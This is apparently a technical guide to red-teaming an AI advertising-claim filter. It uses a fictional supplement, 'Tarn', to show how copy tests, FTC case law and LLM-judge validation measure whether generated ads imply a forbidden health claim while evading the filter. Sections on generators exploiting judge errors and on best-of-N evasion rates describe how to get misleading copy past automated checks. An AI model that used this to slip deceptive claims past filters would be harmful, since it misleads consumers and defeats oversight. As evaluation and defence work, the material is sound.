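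1. **Open question:** "What did the ad tell you about Tarn?" The interviewer then asks, "Anything else?"
2. **Filter question:** "Did the ad say or suggest anything about Tarn and your health?" People who answer "no" or "don't know" skip the next step.
3. **Closed questions:** "Did the ad say or suggest that taking Tarn makes a person less likely to catch a cold?" The answers are "yes", "no" and "don't know". The same question follows about shortening colds and about helping people sleep, in an order that varies between respondents.

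The open question comes first because it can't suggest the claim to anyone. But people mention only what comes to mind, so it misses some who took the claim from the ad. Closed questions catch more of them, but also count some people who say yes to anything. The filter question reduces that problem by letting people who noticed no health message leave before anyone suggests one to them.

The question about sleep is a control question. It asks about something a supplement might plausibly do but the ad never mentions, so the "yes" answers estimate how many people are guessing or agreeing out of politeness. In the Lean Cuisine case, the FTC accepted a control question about sugar. According to Andrews and Maronick, the FTC looks less favourably on control questions about attributes that people associate with the challenged claim, such as cholesterol when the claim is about fat. For the same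 reason, a question about shortening colds would be a poor control for Tarn.

Coders then sort the open answers into categories, ideally without knowing which ad each person saw. The categories have to match the exact wording of the forbidden claim, so "keeps colds away" counts for Tarn but "gets you over a cold faster" and "good for you in winter" do not. In the Lean Cuisine case, Stouffer argued that its ads promised *less* sodium, not *low* sodium. The FTC's coders had counted the two separately and found that 43% to 60% of respondents said "low", while 5% to 14% said "less", "lower" or "reduced".

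The team must also decide whose answers count in the total. ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it said made plastic biodegradable, and the FTC had to decide whether that word implied the plastic would decompose within five years. The company's own expert surveyed 400 people by telephone. Ohlhausen objected in *Partial Dissent of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* that her colleagues had excluded 217 of the answers to reach a figure of 64% to 65%. With everyone included, the figure was no higher than 30%. The most common excluded answer was that it depends on the product, which is a reasonable answer. A test of Tarn should keep everyone who saw the ad in the total, including people who stopped at the filter question.

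### A worked example

Suppose the team shows 200 people the ad that says "Tarn helps maintain a healthy nose and throat all winter." It shows another 200 the control ad, which has the same picture and says "Tarn comes in boxes of thirty." In the first group, 68 people (34%) report that Tarn prevents colds. In the control group, 24 people (12%) do. The estimated net share is

$$\hat s_c=\frac{68}{200}-\frac{24}{200}=0.34-0.12=0.22.$$

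The 12% in the control group may be guessing, saying yes to everything, or assuming that any daily capsule prevents colds. Subtracting that 12% leaves 22 percentage points that the copy seems to have caused.

Another 400 people would give slightly different numbers. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times0.66}{200}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{200}}\approx0.041,$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 30 points. If the threshold $t$ is 10 points, the whole interval lies above it and the team can confidently count the ad as an evasion, provided the filter passed it. If $t$ is 20 points, the test doesn't settle the matter. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 500 people in each group.

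A team that tests many ads should expect some false discoveries. Suppose an ad's true net share is 7 points and 12% of the control group reports the claim. With 200 people in each group, the ad would score 10 points or more about one time in five. The team can guard against this by requiring the lower end of the interval to reach $t$, or by retesting ads that pass narrowly.

Simple subtraction may slightly understate an ad's effect. If 12% of the test group would have reported the claim whatever the ad said, only the other 88% could change their answer, and a 22-point difference between the groups means that 25% of them did. In litigation over Kraft's cheese ads, an expert also treated the difference between the groups as the minimum number of people who took the claim from the ad. Some of the control group had probably seen the real campaign, so the subtraction removed part of the campaign's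 own effect.

The team shouldn't also subtract the answers to the sleep question from the net figure. Both groups include people who agree with everything, so subtracting the control group's answers already accounts for them.

### Choosing the control ad

A control ad should differ from the test ad only in the suspect claim. That is often difficult, and each kind of control has its own weakness.

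| Control | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same ad without the claim | The claim is in one removable part | What remains may still convey the claim |
| Another ad for the same brand | The claim runs through the whole ad | The ads differ in other ways, and the brand may itself suggest the claim |
| No ad | The team wants to know what people already believe | Most people may have seen the campaign already |
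| A corrected version of the ad | The ad may exploit a belief people already hold | Readers may miss or ignore the correction |

Stouffer tested its Lean Cuisine ads against versions with the sodium claim removed. The judge found that the altered ads still had a healthy-eating message likely to suggest low sodium, and called the result "a control that assured the outcome". The same thing could happen with Tarn if the team cut the words about the nose and throat but left "a capsule for winter". Some readers might still conclude that Tarn prevents colds, which would raise the control figure and shrink the net share. A red team has a motive to choose a control that is too bland, because a bland control makes the team's evasions look stronger. A vendor defending a filter has the opposite motive. The team should therefore choose the control before it sees any results.

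Sometimes the claim is part of the product's name, so a control ad can't remove it without changing the product's identity. The FTC accused the maker of Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream, of falsely implying that the product contained aspirin. In a test that used an ad for a competing cream, Mobisyl, as the control, 17% of people who saw the Aspercreme ad listed aspirin as an ingredient without prompting, compared with 1% for Mobisyl. The gap includes the effect of the name, but other differences between the ads could also have contributed. Tarn's neutral name and identical pictures avoid this problem.

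Beliefs that people already hold are harder to deal with. Suppose a rumour has convinced 40% of adults that any winter capsule prevents colds. If 45% of the test group and 40% of the control group report the claim, the net share is only 5 points, and the ad would not count as an evasion. But the maker may still be profiting from a false belief it did not create, which Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) called exploitive misleadingness in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*. As Andrews and Maronick describe it, they tested for this by comparing the ad with a version that corrects the belief. If a Tarn ad with a clear correction brought the share down to 15%, the 30-point difference would show how many people's belief the maker could have corrected.

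The FTC does not always require a survey to control for existing beliefs. It accepted the Lean Cuisine survey without a control ad, partly because testimony showed that consumers thought the meals were *high* in sodium, so their beliefs could hardly explain why so many said "low". It also noted that an advertiser may be liable for exploiting what people already believe. A red team needs the net share to know which copy the filter should have stopped. It should also report the raw shares, because subtracting the control ad's result can hide the effect of ads that exploit existing beliefs.

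### How many misled readers are enough

To count as deceptive, an ad must mislead a "significant minority" of consumers. That minority has no fixed size, but a note in the FTC staff's health guidance says the Commission has found 10% to 22% sufficient. The range comes from the FTC's *ECM Biofilms, Inc* decision, which cites earlier cases about Firestone tyres and the Ab Force, an electronic muscle-stimulation belt sold by Telebrands.

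Neither the note nor the decision specifies whether these percentages are net of a control. If 18% of the test group and 12% of the control group report a claim, the raw figure is within the range but the net figure, 6 points, is well below it. The FTC (2004) relied on a copy test with a control ad against Telebrands, and the company complained that the difference between the groups was almost too small to act on, which suggests that net figures mattered there. But in the Firestone case, the court wrote of an ad that misleads "15% (or 10%) of the buying public" and did not mention a control. Ten points net is therefore a reasonable choice of $t$ for a red team, though the FTC has not endorsed it. It is harder to meet than 10% raw, so it will produce a shorter list of evasions.

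The range is also legally contested. Ohlhausen argued that the FTC had never found a reading reasonable *solely* because a significant minority held it. In her account, the commissioners in the Telebrands case first found the claims in the ads themselves and used the survey as confirmation, and in the Firestone case they rejected the survey as unreliable. The majority answered that the FTC's 1983 policy states the significant-minority rule directly. The Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld the FTC in *ECM BioFilms, Inc v. FTC* (2017) and repeated the phrase about 15% or 10% of buyers. In its *Petition for Issuance of Orders Limiting FTC Enforcement Discretion* (2025), the Alliance for Natural Health USA asks the agency to abandon the rule for health products and require surveys showing that a misleading reading is "commonly held". If the FTC agreed, a sensible $t$ for a supplement might be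 several times higher.

Courts treat surveys differently when one company sues another for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. The company that sues must prove that the ad misleads people, not just that the claim lacks support. According to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), the suing company generally needs consumer survey evidence if the ad is literally true but misleading. It doesn't need that evidence if the ad can have only one meaning in context and that meaning is false.

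These courts can also be stricter about controls. The maker of Advil sued over ads for Aleve, a rival painkiller, and submitted a survey in which 30% to 35% of respondents took away the message that Aleve was more effective and lasted longer. The court criticised the survey for not controlling for what people already thought about the two drugs. It gave more weight to the other side's survey, in which half the respondents already believed that Advil lasts only two to six hours, and it refused to stop the ads. The 30% to 35% is well above the FTC's range, so even a high raw percentage can be weak evidence without a control.

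### The Kraft cheese slices

Kraft's ads in the mid-1980s told parents that each slice of Kraft Singles contained five ounces of milk, and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. Most imitation slices had about as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC charged Kraft with falsely implying that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices.

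While the campaign was running, Kraft replaced "has five ounces" with "is made from five ounces", and later added small print saying that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. An administrative judge found the new wording confusing and the small print too inconspicuous to correct the impression. An automatic rewriter might make these kinds of edits, and a filter that checked each sentence against the product data would have passed them.

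The surveys in the case seemed to show a large effect. Andrews and Maronick report that between 47% and 74% of people shown the challenged ads gave the disputed answers, compared with 0% to 30% of those shown a different Kraft ad. Familiarity with the brand or campaign doesn't explain this difference. The control was open to criticism because it shared the brand, and the campaign had reached 95% of the US population an average of nine times in 1985. But a control group that already knows the campaign should give more of the disputed answers, which would make the difference smaller.

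In its 1991 decision, the FTC based its findings on the commissioners' own reading of the ads rather than on the surveys. The commissioners decided that the claims were clear and said that the survey evidence was consistent with their reading. They overruled the judge on one point, finding that an ad showing a school class having its picture taken did not claim superiority over imitation slices, partly because the survey evidence didn't show that readers took away that claim.

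Kraft appealed, arguing that five commissioners could not reliably guess what consumers would infer and that the law should require surveys for every implied claim. An advertiser could test its ads thoroughly, find no misleading message, and still lose because of the commissioners' intuition. Judge Flaum (1992), in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, rejected the argument. Implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and the FTC may rely on its own analysis for those that are reasonably clear from the ad. The court found it unnecessary to examine Kraft's survey evidence. But it thought Kraft had a strong case on policy grounds, and it urged the FTC to settle on a consistent survey method, because "advertisers and the FTC, it appears, go round and round on this issue".

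A red team can use the court's distinction. If a candidate ad is a misspelled version of "Tarn prevents colds", a few reviewers can confirm that it conveys the claim. Survey money is better spent on copy that careful reviewers could disagree about, such as the testimonial about Ines.

### Leading questions and inattentive respondents

The FTC's main survey in the biodegradable-plastic case shows how much a question's wording can matter. The FTC's expert, Frederick, used Google's survey service, which blocked a web page until the visitor answered a single question. Some visitors saw a plastic container with ECM's "biodegradable" logo, and others saw the container without the logo. Of those who gave a usable time, 56% expected the labelled container to decompose within five years, compared with 21% for the unlabelled one. For a plastic bag, the figures were 57% and 25%.

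ECM called the questions leading because asking how long plastic takes to decompose assumes that "biodegradable" conveys a time. The company thought Frederick should have asked what the word means. The FTC replied that people would then have given definitions, which contain little information about time. Frederick had also phrased the question in a dozen ways, and each person answered only one version, so no earlier question could influence the answer.

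This reply addresses the assumption about time but not a second problem. The logo was too small for many people to read, so Frederick wrote another version of the question that said the container or bag "bears the symbol 'ECM biodegradable'". The 56% and 57% come from that version, in which only the test group read the word "biodegradable" in the question. Ohlhausen recalculated the result for the bag using the version that did not quote the logo, and found an effect of only 10 points within five years. With a different pair of questions, about a water bottle, the effect was 52 points.

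Ohlhausen blamed the design of the questions for the spread. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 10-point figure counts every response, while the 52-point figure excludes answers that gave no usable time, and the products differ. An illegible logo would also make the label look weaker than it is. A copy test therefore needs a readable ad and exactly the same question for both groups.

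ECM also complained that people who only wanted to reach a web page would type anything, and some did write things like "go away". The FTC majority found that about 1% of answers were obvious protests, though Ohlhausen noted that others could be less obvious. Careless answers should be about as common in the test group as in the control group, so they mostly pull the net share towards zero. A red team with many inattentive respondents is therefore more likely to miss a real evasion than to report a false one.

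The FTC asks whether a survey is reliable enough to be informative, not whether it is perfect, and gives less weight to one with serious flaws. A red team can apply the same standard to its own tests, as long as it records the exact questions, the control ad and the number of people excluded, so that others can judge the result.

### What a red team can afford to test

In 2002, the FTC put the cost of a copy test for a common consumer product at $20,000 to $50,000, excluding design. The price depended on how hard it was to find suitable people, how long the interview took and how many ads were tested. Online recruitment has made surveys cheaper, and Frederick chose Google's service partly for that reason. But a generator produces copy far faster than anyone can survey readers about it. If a search leaves 10,000 candidate ads for Tarn, showing each one to 200 people would take two million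 interviews, or more than 160,000 hours of respondents' time at five minutes per interview.

Sharing a control group reduces the number of participants needed. Suppose the team selects 25 ads that all use the same picture and layout. Testing each against its own control, with 200 people per group, takes 10,000 people. Using a single control group of 1,000 reduces the total to 6,000 and narrows the interval in the worked example from about 8 points on either side to about 7. But all 25 results then depend on the same control group. If people in that group happen to report the claim unusually often, every ad will look less misleading than it is.

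The 25 ads should imply the claim in different ways and include some that the judge scored low, because testing only high-scoring ads can't reveal evasions that the judge missed. Even then, the survey covers one candidate in 400, and the team has only the judge's estimate for the rest.

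## Checking judge models against human readers

A red team needs to know how often its judge model disagrees with human readers, and it has to keep checking because the generator's search changes the kind of copy the judge evaluates.

### What the judge predicts

A judge can say whether an ad conveys the forbidden claim, or it can estimate the share of readers who take the claim from the ad. The yes-or-no question is simpler but easy to misread, because a model asked whether an ad "conveys that Tarn prevents colds" will probably answer for a typical reader. In the worked copy test, the nose-and-throat ad had a net share of 22%, so the right answer for a typical reader is no, but at a threshold of 10 points the ad is an evasion. The prompt should therefore state the threshold, for instance by asking whether the copy would make at least one more reader in ten report the claim than an ad about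 boxes would.

A judge model asked for a number won't necessarily give a share of readers either. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges often rated the same response differently on different tries, and Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average rating between 7 and 8 out of 10. If a judge like that gave the nose-and-throat ad 0.6, the number might not correspond to 60% of readers.

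In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used language models to replicate three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models were better at identifying which factors affect people's judgments than at estimating how large those effects are. If that holds for ads, a judge model may correctly identify that the word "winter" helps to convey the claim but misjudge how many readers it sways.

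Two models can also disagree about the same material. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label commercial content in YouTube videos for children and compared the labels with GPT-5.6-luna's. GPT-5.6-luna found a misleading claim in 128 cases where GPT-5.4 found none. A legal expert helped to review samples, but the study did not measure agreement between human annotators, so it is unclear which model was closer to human judgement.

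### Simulated consumers

A team can use silicon sampling, in which one model simulates many readers instead of estimating the share directly. Each simulated reader gets an age, a sex and a shopping history, sees one ad in a separate session and answers the copy-test questions. The team counts the answers for each ad and subtracts the control ad's count from the test ad's.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) compared simulated consumers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about personal care products. Asking models directly for ratings gave unrealistic distributions, so the researchers had the models write answers and worked out each rating from the answer's meaning. The results reached 90% of human test–retest reliability, which is how closely people's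 answers match when a survey is repeated. The surveys measured intention to buy rather than beliefs about the product. Several of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive or for PyMC Labs, a consultancy.

The results for advertising images are much worse. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, Tsai and Lai (2026) reran six published experiments on visual marketing with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as participants. Both models described the images correctly, but no configuration reproduced more than two of the six human effects. In one case, a model judged a product more comfortable with an angular logo than with a round one, the opposite of what people had said. Tarn's test avoids this problem by using a plain picture of a box, but a live filter has to deal with images. Tsai and Lai also cite better results for text, where a model predicted the outcomes of 70 survey experiments about as accurately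 as pooled human forecasters.

When Tsai and Lai told the models what the original studies had found, the average answers moved towards the human ones, but the spread of answers stayed below half the human spread. A narrow spread matters more for a claim filter than for most market research, because the filter's threshold concerns a minority of readers. If 22% of real readers take a claim from an ad and nearly every simulated reader gives the most likely answer, the share measured in the simulation will be close to zero.

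Simulated panels are also less accurate on unfamiliar questions. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, cite a study in which simulated answers came within about 4 percentage points of real ones on a frequently polled question, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. Every ad a generator writes is new, and a 10-point error is as large as the threshold. If the panel is wrong about both ads in the same way, subtracting the control ad's result should cancel some of the error.

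Tigre and Souto distinguish panels with the wrong mix of people from panels that misrepresent how those people would answer. If a Tarn panel has too many young adults, the team can give their answers less weight. If the model misjudges how young adults read the ad, reweighting can't help, and the team can detect the error only with answers from real young adults.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method based on demographics, and on the values questions every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. These errors are acceptable for a claim filter because it needs only the share of readers who give each answer, and the models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well. *Silicon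 Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) makes the same distinction between matching each person's answer and matching the distribution.

The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. A simulated panel of older people, for example, could therefore seriously mislead a team about an ad aimed at that group.

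None of these studies measured what people thought an ad had told them. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends simulated consumers for collecting ideas and piloting research, but advises against using them to estimate how common a belief is. For Tarn, a simulated panel might suggest interpretations that reviewers had missed, which the team could add to its questionnaire. If the team also uses the panel to estimate how many people share each interpretation, those estimates need the same checks as any other judge's.

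### Scores for a judge

To check a judge, the team needs ads that it has both copy-tested and run through the judge. Suppose it has 200 such ads, and 80 of them reached the threshold in the copy test.

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy test reaches $t$ | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Copy test falls short of $t$ | 30 | 90 | 120 |

Sensitivity is the share of claim-conveying ads that the judge marks, here 64 of 80, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of the other ads that it leaves unmarked, here 90 of 120, or 0.75. Youden's index is the sum of the two minus 1. It is 0.55 for this judge, 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that marks ads at random.

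The judge and the copy test agree on 154 of the 200 ads, or 77%, but they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge says yes to 47% of the ads and the copy test to 40%, so chance alone would produce agreement on $0.47\times0.40+0.53\times0.60$, or 50.6%, of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.770-0.506}{1-0.506}\approx0.53.$$

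Kappa depends on the share of ads that convey the claim. If only 10% did, a judge with the same error rates would have a kappa of 0.29. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore better for comparing judges tested on different sets of ads.

A judge that estimates shares also needs a calibration check. The team sorts ads into bins by the judge's estimate and compares each bin's average estimate with its average net share in the copy tests. If ads scored around 0.6 mislead 22% of readers and ads scored around 0.3 mislead 8%, the judge is badly calibrated but still useful, because the team can convert its scores. Converting scores can't fix a judge that ranks the ads in the wrong order. In tests like the worked example, with 200 readers per group, sampling error would make even a perfect judge appear to miss by about 3 percentage points on average.

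Human reviewers disagree too, so it is reasonable to ask whether the judge disagrees with them more than they do with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test, but it requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test works as follows:

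1. Draw a random sample of ads and, for each one, three of its human labels.
2. Calculate how well the labels agree beyond chance.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each ad with the judge's, and calculate the agreement again.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, its labels increase disagreement by less than 10%.

About 100 items were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompting method.

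This test suits trained reviewers better than survey respondents. If 22% of readers infer a claim from an ad and the rest don't, they disagree because the ad affects them differently, and no judge should be expected to resolve that disagreement. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where people agree at least fairly well, and they warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. In misleading advertising, the smaller group is often the one the ad misled.

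Reducing each ad to a single correct label can also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow several correct ratings. The team should record the share of readers who gave each answer alongside each ad's yes-or-no label.

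### Covert ads on RedNote

*CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human annotators on 4,992 posts from the Chinese social platform RedNote. The task was to detect covert ads, regardless of what they claimed. The annotators labelled 612 posts, about 12%, as covert ads. People found the task hard too, and the annotators' initial agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65.

Among models that saw no labelled examples, GPT-4o had the best F1 score, 59.7%. It caught 83.6% of the covert ads, but only 46.4% of the posts it flagged were covert ads. Those figures imply a specificity of about 0.87. Because most posts were harmless, GPT-4o would still flag about 22% of all posts, nearly twice the true share of covert ads.

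The models often flagged posts without clear evidence, including some unrelated to any product. More detailed criteria in the prompt did not improve performance, and labelled examples helped only a few models. Training on human labels worked much better, raising the F1 score of Qwen2.5-7B from 42.1% to 75.6%. Apparently a model could learn the annotators' standards more easily from their decisions than from a description.

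The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably score higher. The difference between instructing and training may persist, which is a reason to train a judge on copy-test results instead of writing ever longer prompts. But each training run could draw on about 4,000 labelled posts, and a team could not afford that many copy tests, because each ad needs hundreds of readers, whereas one annotator can label a post.

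### Correcting the judge's count

Judges with known error rates can still help to estimate how many ads in a large pile convey the claim. Let $\pi$ be the true share of ads in the pile that reach the threshold, and $p$ the share that the judge marks. The judge marks a fraction $Se$ (its sensitivity) of the ads that convey the claim. It also wrongly marks a fraction $1-Sp$ of the others, where $Sp$ is its specificity. Together,

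$$p=\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp)=\pi\,(Se+Sp-1)+(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same steps for language models.

Suppose 300 ads for Tarn passed the filter, and the judge marks 120 of them, or 40%, as conveying the claim. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75,

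$$\pi=\frac{0.40+0.75-1}{0.80+0.75-1}=\frac{0.15}{0.55}\approx0.27,$$

or about 82 ads. To check, the judge should correctly mark about 65 of those 82 and wrongly mark about 55 of the other 218, which adds up to 120. Nearly half the marked ads are false alarms. The formula doesn't identify them, so the team still needs a copy test before it calls any particular ad an evasion.

This judge's raw count is too high when fewer than about 56% of the ads convey the claim, and too low when more do.

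The corrected figure is much less certain than the raw one. Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles the sampling error, and the error rates are themselves estimates. If the team measured them on $m_1$ ads that convey the claim and $m_0$ that don't, and $n$ is the number of ads in the pile, the approximate variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{(1-\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\dfrac{\pi^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2},$$

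as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The table applies this to the 27% for Tarn, treating the 300 ads as a sample of what the generator produces.

| Ads used to measure the error rates | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, so the rates are exact | 17% to 37% |
| 200, of which 80 convey the claim | 12% to 42% |
| 25, of which 5 convey the claim | 0% to 59% |

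The approximation is rough for only 25 ads, but a survey that small clearly can't support a useful correction. El and Zou compared GPT-4o with people on even fewer texts, 20 sales pitches.

If the team can afford to copy-test 200 ads, it may do better without the correction. Surveying 200 randomly chosen passing ads would estimate the share directly, to within about plus or minus 6 points. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to estimate a share directly. When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 before calibration can give the narrower interval, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of ads. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

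The correction saves more work when a team measures the error rates once and applies them many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different peer reviewers were similar. The researchers measured the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, then used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. They widened the interval to account for uncertainty in the rates by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with rates drawn at random from the plausible range. They acknowledged that the method assumes constant error rates across all the pairs, an assumption that the generator's search makes unsafe in red-teaming.

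### When the generator selects for the judge's mistakes

A generator that keeps the drafts with the highest judge scores keeps two kinds of copy: drafts that really mislead readers, and drafts that the judge overrates. The top score is therefore too high on average, even if the judge's errors across all drafts average zero. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem, in which a model proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that tests best. Applied to a judge, the expected overstatement for the best of $N$ drafts is

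$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N+b.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between drafts. The factor $\kappa_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and $b$ is any error common to all the drafts.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.15, half the variance is real and $b$ is zero. The judge then scores the best of 10 drafts about 12 points too high, and the best of 100 about 19 points too high. If the average draft misleads 10% of readers, the judge would give the best of 100 a score of about 0.48, but that draft would actually mislead about 29% of readers. The search did find more misleading copy, but only half the apparent improvement is real.

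When a judge gives yes-or-no labels, selecting drafts by those labels lowers its specificity. A judge with a specificity of 0.75 wrongly flags one harmless draft in four. If the generator writes ten harmless drafts and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one of them 94% of the time. If the generator keeps a flagged draft whenever there is one, the judge's specificity on the harmless ads it keeps falls to 0.06.

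The correction can't fix this if the team uses the old error rates. With ten drafts per ad, a set containing no evasions would get a corrected share of 126%, which is obviously wrong. With only two drafts per ad, the judge would flag 44% of such a set, and the corrected share would be a plausible 34%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the new ads contain a different share of violations, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but selecting drafts by the judge's score changes both.

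A judge's error rates can shift even without selection. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge had a Youden's index of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to the other model's produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A team could make the same mistake if it checked its judge on human-written ads, or on last month's generator, and applied those error rates to the current generator's copy.

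*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well judges assess the outputs of attacks. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open chatbots and collected human ratings for 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. Human raters considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. The paper gives the same counts but swaps the percentages. On a balanced subset, four other judges were only slightly more accurate than chance.

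Best-of-N sampling benefited most from these errors. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some topics almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

The coin-flip result probably exaggerates how poor the judges are in general. People rated only outputs that one judge had already marked as harmful, so every harmless output in the data was one that a judge had misclassified, and similar judges are likely to misclassify it too. The judges were also specialised models, some old, and the outputs were chatbot answers rated for harm, not ads. But a red team's sample is selected in much the same way, since the team mostly looks at copy that its own judge has marked.

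Judges also miss harmful outputs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of harmful outputs could raise the share a safety judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. If a judge for Tarn missed claims made in a chatty style, a generator guided by the judge's scores would stop writing chatty ads, and the team would not learn that the filter passes them.

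Better instructions may reduce the inflation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges picked the best of 16 computer programs, and the researchers checked the picks by running tests. Changing one word of the instruction, from strict to lenient, moved some judges from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many. Judges that could solve the problem did better when they committed to their own solution first, but a considerable gap remained. For ads, the judge could write down the copy's message about Tarn before seeing the forbidden claim, much as copy tests start with open questions. Nobody seems to have tested this on ads.

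### Surveying the generator's own winners

A more dependable remedy is to run copy tests after every round of search on a random sample of the generator's winners, meaning the ads that passed the filter and that the judge marked. If readers confirm 10 of 25, about 40% of that round's winners are real evasions, with an interval of roughly 20% to 60%. This estimate requires no assumption about the judge's error rates. Testing only the 25 highest-scoring ads would not show how many of the other winners are real evasions.

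The team also needs to survey some passing drafts that the judge did not mark. Suppose 1,000 drafts pass and the judge marks 200. The team surveys 20 of the marked drafts and readers confirm 8, which suggests 80 evasions among the 200. It surveys 20 of the unmarked drafts and readers find the claim in 1, which suggests 40 evasions among the other 800. The judge's sensitivity is about $80/120$, or 0.67. The estimate of 40 missed evasions is very rough because it is based on a single draft, but without surveying unmarked drafts, the team would have assumed that the judge missed none.

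When the team surveys a random sample of all the passing drafts, the judge's labels can still make the estimate more precise. One method, prediction-powered inference, takes the share of the sample that readers confirmed and adjusts it for any difference between the share the judge marked in the sample and the share it marked among all the passing drafts. In Fiedler's simulations, this was more reliable than reusing old error rates. For the judge in the worked example and a sample of 200 from a very large set of drafts, it would narrow the interval from about ±6 percentage points to about ±5. The method doesn't help within a group of winners if the judge marked all of them.

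The team can also use the survey results to retrain or recalibrate the judge, but the next round of search will then favor ads that the new judge gets wrong. The team therefore has to survey a fresh sample each round, and should set aside some of the surveyed ads for checking the judge instead of training it. Before reporting the most misleading ad it found, the team should test that ad again with new readers, because the highest of 25 survey results is also likely to be partly luck.

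## Measuring the evasion rate

An evasion rate is the share of a stated set of attempts that evade the filter, given a stated number of tries. One experiment can yield several very different rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 candidate ads for Tarn. The filter passes 300, of which an estimated 82 convey the forbidden claim, as in the example of correcting a judge's count. Of the 700 blocked ads, 400 convey it. The last column of the table shows the rates if the generator writes another 1,000 harmless ads about boxes and the filter passes them all.

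| Rate | Calculation | Result | With 1,000 more ads about boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that pass | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 65% |
| Candidates that are evasions | 82 of 1,000 | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| Passing ads that are evasions | 82 of 300 | 27% | 6.3% |
| Claim-conveying ads that pass | 82 of 482 | 17% | 17% |

The 17% figure describes the filter best because it is the only one that padding doesn't affect. It also takes the most work to measure, because the team has to find out how many of the blocked ads convey the claim. The 8.2% figure depends on both the filter and the generator, so it is suited to estimating what an advertiser with this generator could achieve.

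### Repeated tries

An advertiser with several tries needs only one to succeed. If each try independently has a probability $p$ of 8.2% of succeeding, the formula for best-of-N sampling, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives about a 57% chance of at least one success in $k = 10$ tries.

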